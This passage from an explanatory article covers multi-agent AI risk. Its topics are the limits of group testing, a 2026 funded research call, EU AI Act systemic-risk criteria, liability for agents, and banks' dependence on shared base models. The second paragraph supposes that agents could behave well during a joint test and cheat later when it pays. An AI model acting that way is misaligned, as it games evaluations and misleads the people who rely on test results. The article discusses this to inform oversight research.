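Testing many agents together could measure harm that a single-agent test can't detect, but it is hard to decide which groups to test. Agents from ten vendors can form 1,013 different groups of two or more vendors, even before testers vary the number of agents or their instructions.

Test results can also go out of date quickly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of a booking agent that passes a test against a handful of others. Six months later, it competes for scarce places with dozens of agents that have adapted their strategies. The agent's own release helped change these conditions, so a developer would have to keep updating the test. Other owners' agents might also behave well in a joint test and cheat later, when they would gain from it.

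The research call of June 2026 is an attempt to improve such tests. Google DeepMind announced it with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and Google.org. According to the announcement, large groups of agents may suddenly develop new behaviour, and researchers lack the tools to predict, measure or monitor this. The funders asked for proposals on realistic test environments, the science of agent networks, infrastructure for identity and reputation, and ways to oversee agents already in use.

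Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* explains that most groups of agents still work for a single principal, and that more complex systems with several principals are only beginning to appear. The funders expect companies to solve some of the resulting problems, and ask applicants to explain why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the ones they want to study. Grants last one or two years and go up to $1 million. The total of $10 million would pay for ten projects at that maximum, or 33 at $300,000 each. The funders planned to choose the projects in autumn 2026, so most results will probably arrive in 2027 and 2028. By then, the agents in use may be quite different from those the researchers set out to study.

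### Reach, tools and dependence in law

The European Union's AI Act takes some account of a model's reach and tools. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The European Commission can also designate models below that level, based on criteria in Annex XIII that include a model's autonomy, tools and number of users. The act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it. Developers of designated models must test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

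These criteria describe one model at a time. The patients' and hospitals' agents that together lengthened waits could run on models that each meet the act's requirements. Liability is also hard to assign in such cases, because no single participant made the decisive mistake. Hadfield and Koh consider making an agent's registered owner responsible for everything it does, but few legal systems hold people liable for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent. The alternative is to treat the agent as a legal person, which could own assets for a court to seize. They also suggest licensing agents that work in fields such as law, finance or critical infrastructure, much as human professionals are licensed.

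Financial law deals more directly with dependence. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and to have an exit plan for any of these services that supports a critical function. Supervisors can use the registers to look for suppliers that many banks depend on. With agents, they may also have to check which base model each supplier uses, because ten banks could buy from ten software companies that all use the same one. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities from many countries, reported in October 2025 that these authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring AI.

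An exit plan that works for one bank may fail when every bank needs it at once. If 50 banks plan to switch to the same backup model, its developer may not have enough computing power to serve them all on the day the first model goes out of service.
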